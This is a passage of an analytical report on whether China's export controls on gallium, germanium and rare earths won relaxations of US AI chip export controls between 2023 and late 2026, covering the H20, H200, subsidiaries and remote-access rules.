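| November 2026 | Rule on remote access | Threat of countermeasures, then a longer suspension | New rule took effect |

### Gallium and germanium, 2023–2024

China's commerce ministry announced on 3 July 2023 that exports of gallium and germanium would require licences, three days after the Netherlands published new export rules for some of ASML's machines. The ministry cited national security, but Wei Jianguo, a former vice-minister of commerce, told China Daily that the controls were only a start and that China would go further if the restrictions on its technology industry continued.

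The US continued to tighten its controls. In October 2023 BIS extended them to the A800 and H800, and three days after it announced the rule, China added licence requirements for graphite exports. China did the same for antimony in August 2024. BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory on 2 December 2024, and the next day MOFCOM banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States and openly accused Washington of turning trade and technology into weapons. Six weeks later the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule.

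China restricted exports of four minerals over 18 months, but Washington withdrew none of its chip controls. The restrictions may have done too little harm to change US policy, because traders in other countries kept selling the metals to American buyers. Biden's officials also refused to bargain. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said after visiting Beijing in August 2023 that she had turned down a request to ease the controls because the United States doesn't negotiate over national security.

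### Rare earths and the H20

By spring 2025 China had a stronger means of putting pressure on the United States, whose president, Donald Trump, liked to bargain. China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) introduced export licences for rare earths on 4 April, two days after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world. On 9 April Washington told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. Because the rare earth licences came first, China can't have introduced them to get the H20 restriction lifted, although it could use them for that later.

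Chip controls became part of the bargaining over the next three months. In Geneva in May, China agreed to suspend its non-tariff retaliation, but magnets remained scarce. Washington responded by stopping sales of chip-design software and jet engine parts to China. After talks in London in June, China approved more rare earth exports and the United States lifted the new restrictions. The restriction on chip-design software had lasted about five weeks.

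On 14 July Nvidia announced that the government had promised it licences for the H20. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told Congress in June that Washington was not trading chips for rare earths, but in July he called the H20 a negotiating chip that the United States had used in Geneva and London. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets."

No other official statement ties a chip concession to minerals so directly, but both men had a motive to make the link, because a decision that pleased Nvidia looked better if it was made in exchange for magnets. In the same interview, Lutnick said the decision was also meant to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. That was Jensen Huang's argument, and Huang had met Trump at the White House four days before Nvidia's announcement.

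China's behaviour afterwards also suggests that it wanted other concessions more than the H20. Within weeks, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the chip, and officials discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October. The Financial Times reported in August that Chinese officials had asked for looser limits on high-bandwidth memory, which would have helped Huawei far more, but Washington kept those limits.

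### The subsidiaries rule and the Busan truce

The best evidence that mineral restrictions can change US policy concerns a rule about companies rather than chips. On 29 September 2025, BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to subsidiaries at least half owned by listed companies. Until then, a listed company could often buy American goods through a subsidiary that BIS hadn't named. The new rule covered such subsidiaries automatically, which mattered for chipmaking equipment and its parts.

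MOFCOM published its much wider rare earth controls ten days later. It complained that Washington had introduced a string of restrictions since trade talks in Madrid in September, and said the subsidiaries rule affected thousands of Chinese companies. American negotiators denied that the controls were a proportionate reply, and Trump threatened an extra tariff of 100%. China had probably prepared the measures earlier and used the American rule as an occasion to introduce them, since ten days is very little time to draft several detailed sets of controls.

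Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan on 30 October. China's commerce ministry then announced that Washington would suspend the subsidiaries rule for a year and that Beijing would suspend its October controls for the same period. Both suspensions began on 10 November, six weeks after the American rule took effect.

The subsidiaries rule is still suspended. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. The bureau published the notice on the same day that China extended its own suspension to the same date. The notice doesn't mention China or minerals and gives no reason for the extension, but the matching dates strongly suggest an exchange.

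China benefited because, for 14 months, listed companies will have been able to use unlisted subsidiaries to buy any American goods that no other rule covers. Minerals were probably only part of the reason, because the Busan deal also included tariffs, port fees and soybeans. American companies wanted relief too. Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, had expected the rule to cost it about $600 million in sales in its 2026 financial year.

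The Busan meeting also showed a limit to what China could get. Trump had said beforehand that he might discuss Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B300. According to The Wall Street Journal, his senior advisers persuaded him not to, and Blackwell chips remain off the market in China.

### The H200 decision

Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. He had met Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, again five days earlier. Trump said he had told Xi, who had "responded positively". He mentioned jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers in the announcement but not minerals, and China had made no new mineral threat since the two leaders met in Busan.

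The public record points much more towards Nvidia, the government's share of the revenue, and the theory that American chips would keep China dependent as reasons for offering China the H200 than towards minerals, though Trump may have wanted to keep the truce pleasant, or officials may have discussed minerals privately. China has shown little interest in the offer. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent describing "a paucity of orders" for the H200, which he attributed to China's efforts to build its own chips.

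The H200 differs from the 2025 concessions in another way. The three restrictions that Washington dropped during mineral talks were all new:

- The licence requirement for the H20 was about three months old.
- The restriction on chip-design software was about five weeks old.
- The subsidiaries rule was six weeks old.

In each case, bargaining returned the controls roughly to where they had been at the start of the year, leaving the 2022 and 2023 chip rules and the 2024 limits on memory in place. The H200 decision did loosen an older control, but it is the decision with the weakest link to minerals. China's leverage has therefore been much more effective at reversing the latest American restrictions than at loosening older ones.

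### The summits and blacklists of 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. None of these meetings produced an announced relaxation of the chip controls. The May summit created a framework for "strategic stability". In September the two governments extended the truce by two months and discussed an AI dialogue and tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports on each side.

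Bessent said that the September talks had explored whether the two countries could reach "a bigger deal", according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). He also said that China was buying the soybeans it had promised, but complained that it was buying too few other farm products. Mineral deliveries have disappointed Washington as well. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), a Reuters analysis published by AsiaOne, reports that rare earth shipments are still far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025.

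Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group, quoted in that analysis, thinks China has gained an easing of the technology embargo while the United States has gained nothing strategically. The easing she describes seems to come mostly from decisions made in 2025. Bessent said in November that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy, so the 2026 summits hadn't raised the limit.

Two Chinese reprisals between the summits show how carefully Beijing chooses its targets. On 8 June the Pentagon added dozens of companies, including Alibaba and Baidu, to its list of those it says support China's military. On 22 June MOFCOM banned exports of dual-use goods, which have civilian and military uses, to ten American companies, including MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, the two at the centre of American plans to replace Chinese supply. The ban also covers anyone in another country who passes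 on such goods from China.

Analysts interviewed in *China moves against US rare earth, defence firms in 'calibrated' response* (Kok, 2026) called China's reply measured, partly because the listed companies depend little on China and MOFCOM had spared Nvidia and other big chipmakers. Shanghai Metals Market, in *China Hits Back*, also considers the effect on Chinese magnet exports mostly symbolic, but expects higher costs and delays for American rare earth projects. China's listing was a response to the Pentagon's blacklist rather than to a chip control, and there is no sign that it got any company off the Pentagon's list. It was more likely meant to slow the construction of alternatives to Chinese supply, which would keep China's minerals useful as leverage for longer.

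In August, China responded to American restrictions on Chinese telecoms equipment, drones and robots by tightening controls on its own drone exports, blacklisting six American organisations and starting a security review of imported printers and copiers. China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry calling the response "overall restrained". None of the announced measures restricted rare earths, though China could have included them.

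### Remote access and the November summit

The November 2026 rule is the hardest test of China's leverage. *China weighs response to US chip curbs before Trump summit* (Stan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's account of an unwritten bargain behind the truce, in which Washington holds off on new technology restrictions and China keeps exporting minerals. The United States broke its side of the bargain on 16 November, three days before Trump was to meet Xi in Shenzhen, by announcing a rule that could cut off a large part of China's compute.

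BIS acknowledged that the Treasury helped write the rule, and Treasury Secretary Bessent also leads the trade talks. The rule therefore can't have been an accident by officials unaware of the truce.

According to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), MOFCOM replied the next day that the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents and that China would take countermeasures if Washington insisted on "going its own way". It also asked for talks. The rule took effect on the day of the summit. AsiaOne notes that Beijing's official summary of the meeting mentioned neither chip controls nor rare earths.

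Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that on 24 November MOFCOM extended its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January 2027. The extension also covers superhard materials and the stricter checks on graphite. BIS had put Megaspeed on the Entity List the day before the extension. China could have retaliated without issuing a new order, because the suspension was due to end on 27 November and the ban would then have returned.

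The rare earth extension is weaker evidence, because China announced it on 9 November, a week before the American rule. AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026) describes it as part of a package that also covered tariffs, port fees and restrictions on named American companies. China said it was carrying out the presidents' September agreement. It could have cancelled the extension after 16 November and apparently didn't, but that is weaker evidence than a new decision would have been.

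By early December there was no public sign of a mineral countermeasure. China had responded within one day in December 2024, ten days in October 2025 and two weeks in June 2026, so nearly three weeks without a response is unusual. The delay isn't conclusive, because Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and Beijing may want to see what it can get there first.

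### Failed deterrence or a threat kept in reserve

One reading is that China's leverage failed. If the threat of losing minerals could stop American chip controls, it should have stopped this rule, which affects far more compute than sales of H20 or H200 chips have supplied. Washington acted days before a summit, when a quarrel would have been most embarrassing, and China then extended a concession.

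The other reading is that China saved its threat for a better moment. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, told Reuters that Beijing has learned to fulfil its promises step by step instead of all at once. Short extensions fit this approach. The first suspension lasted about a year and the next one two months, so American companies now have to worry about supply again sooner. Exporters must also still apply for a licence for each of the 16 US entities while China's ban on them is suspended (Xinhua, *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities*, 2026), so MOFCOM can slow or refuse shipments without ending the truce.

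The two readings are compatible. China failed to prevent the rule from being issued, but it may still influence how BIS applies it, because both Chinese suspensions end before the 17 February deadline for data centres that already serve Chinese customers. Beijing can therefore ask for generous licences in return for extending the suspensions again, and Washington could agree without changing the rule's text.

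The extensions may also be short simply because MOFCOM reused an earlier interval. In September, Bessent and his Chinese counterpart had already chosen two months to give themselves time for a larger trade deal.

### Controls withdrawn, never issued or enforced late

Mineral restrictions could weaken the chip controls in three ways, and each leaves a different kind of evidence. Withdrawn controls are the easiest to identify because governments publish the changes. The H20 licences, the restriction on design software and the subsidiaries rule all have known dates. It is uncertain whether mineral restrictions caused these changes, and the best evidence would be negotiators' notes showing what each side asked for and offered in return.

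Controls that officials prepared but never issued may be more important, and they are much harder to find. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the Commerce Department had told its export control staff to avoid tough measures against China during the trade talks. Reuters reported in February 2026 that the administration had shelved several technology restrictions before Trump's trip to Beijing. The shelved measures were mostly limits on Chinese equipment and services in the United States, so shelving them didn't give China any chips.

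The best evidence of what mineral restrictions have won would be dated drafts of export rules, especially rules that BIS sent for White House review and then withdrew. The history of the remote access rule matters most, because Chinese companies may be renting about 25 times as much compute abroad as all the licensed H200s in mainland China provide. If officials had a finished rule ready months earlier and held it back for the sake of minerals, China gained more compute from its leverage this way than through all the chip sales Washington approved. If they hadn't drafted a rule, China gained little this way. Minerals can't explain the whole delay, because Washington had left overseas rental largely open since 2022, before China restricted any of these minerals.

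AsiaOne reports that the administration is considering a rule that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese AI models. If officials drop the proposal just before the truce is extended, that would suggest China can still prevent new measures.

Delayed enforcement is the hardest outcome to attribute to mineral restrictions. Commerce listed Megaspeed after months of delay, four days after the Shenzhen summit, which is consistent with officials protecting the talks. But Huang had resigned from Nvidia that month, so they may have been protecting the company. Internal emails could show which explanation is right, as could comparing how long BIS takes to act on Chinese cases in the weeks before a summit and at other times, if the comparison includes cases in which Nvidia has no interest.

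### Nvidia, the trade deal and domestic politics

Nvidia's lobbying and China's mineral restrictions both push Washington to allow chip sales, so we can't tell from the H20 and H200 decisions how much each mattered. The H200 decision is still the best evidence of Nvidia's influence. The best evidence that minerals gave China leverage is the suspension of the subsidiaries rule, in which Nvidia had little direct stake. Washington suspended that rule on the same terms and for the same period as China suspended its rare earth controls.

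In November 2026, the United States tightened its chip controls within days of changes in the domestic politics of chips, although China's hold on rare earths had hardly changed since the summer. Huang had resigned, and Stanciuc (2026), in *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs*, says that calls for tighter restrictions then grew. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) adds that Democrats had just won both chambers of Congress, and Morrison Foerster mentions predictions that Congress would examine the administration's approach closely. This suggests that domestic pressure can outweigh minerals, although a single case is weak evidence.

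The wish for a trade deal is the hardest rival explanation to rule out, because minerals are part of the deal. Trump also wants farm sales, lower trade barriers and successful summits. IANS's *US, China extend trade truce to January 10 ahead of Trump-Xi meet* (2026), citing The New York Times, describes the truce as American restraint on tariffs and other restrictions in return for rare earth supplies. By that account, minerals are the main thing Washington gets. But the administration tightened the controls in November while shipments were slow, which one would not expect if minerals were its main gain in every negotiation.

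### Whether to trade controls for minerals

One argument for trading is that a limited concession can keep magnets coming until the new refineries and magnet plants open. The United States may also give up little, as with the H20, which Chinese companies hardly bought once they could. It gives up especially little when it trades one rule for another, because either side can reverse the trade. BIS could let the subsidiaries rule return on 11 January, having lost only its control over sales made in the meantime.

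Critics object that making one concession invites another demand. *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), from the Select Committee on the CCP, quotes the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, saying that the best American AI chips are "simply not for sale" to China. Chatham House says uncertainty about American policy gives allies a reason not to rely on American AI systems for their security. In return for concessions, China promises export licences rather than a set tonnage of minerals, so it can slow deliveries after the United States has acted.

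The critics have a stronger case against selling chips for minerals than against suspending rules. Selling chips trades something lasting for shipments that are used up within months, and Washington can't recall the chips if the deal breaks down. Suspending a rule for a fixed period is a fairer exchange, because both sides can end their concessions at the same time. The Busan truce tied the suspension only to dates. Washington could improve on that by tying each extension to the tonnes of dysprosium, terbium and yttrium that arrive.

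As the critics also argue, because Washington has mostly traded away restrictions that were only weeks old, either government now has an incentive to introduce a harsh measure simply to have something to suspend. China's October 2025 controls may have been such a measure. If so, China gave up very little in the trade, and the United States may have given up a rule it wanted to keep in return for the removal of one that China might never have fully enforced.

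### What January 2027 would reveal

The truce, the suspension of the subsidiaries rule and the suspension of China's October controls all end on 10 January. The ban on gallium, germanium and antimony returns on 28 January unless China acts again. Beijing can therefore extend the wider truce and still let the narrower ban return as a direct answer to the remote access rule, a choice it didn't have in 2025.

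If it does so, the reading that China was keeping its threat in reserve will look right. If China instead renews everything for a year while BIS enforces the rule strictly, China's leverage will have failed both to prevent the rule and to soften it. Another round of two-month extensions would reveal very little, since it is likely under both readings.

The most important evidence may come from BIS rather than MOFCOM. China would have made a substantial gain if BIS granted most applications from data centres with Chinese customers, postponed the February deadline, or narrowed the rule soon after a Chinese extension. If BIS refused to license large Chinese tenants and mineral shipments then remained steady, that would show that Washington can tighten the chip controls without losing its mineral supply.

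If the truce collapsed over tariffs, the return of mineral controls would be weak evidence of retaliation over chips. Courts have struck down some of Trump's tariffs, and his administration has said it plans to replace them under another law. China warned in November that it would adjust its own tariffs in response. Customs data would help to distinguish the two causes. If magnet shipments fell to the United States but not to Europe in December and January, before any tariff change, that would suggest China had begun to retaliate quietly for the November rule while keeping its formal suspensions in place.
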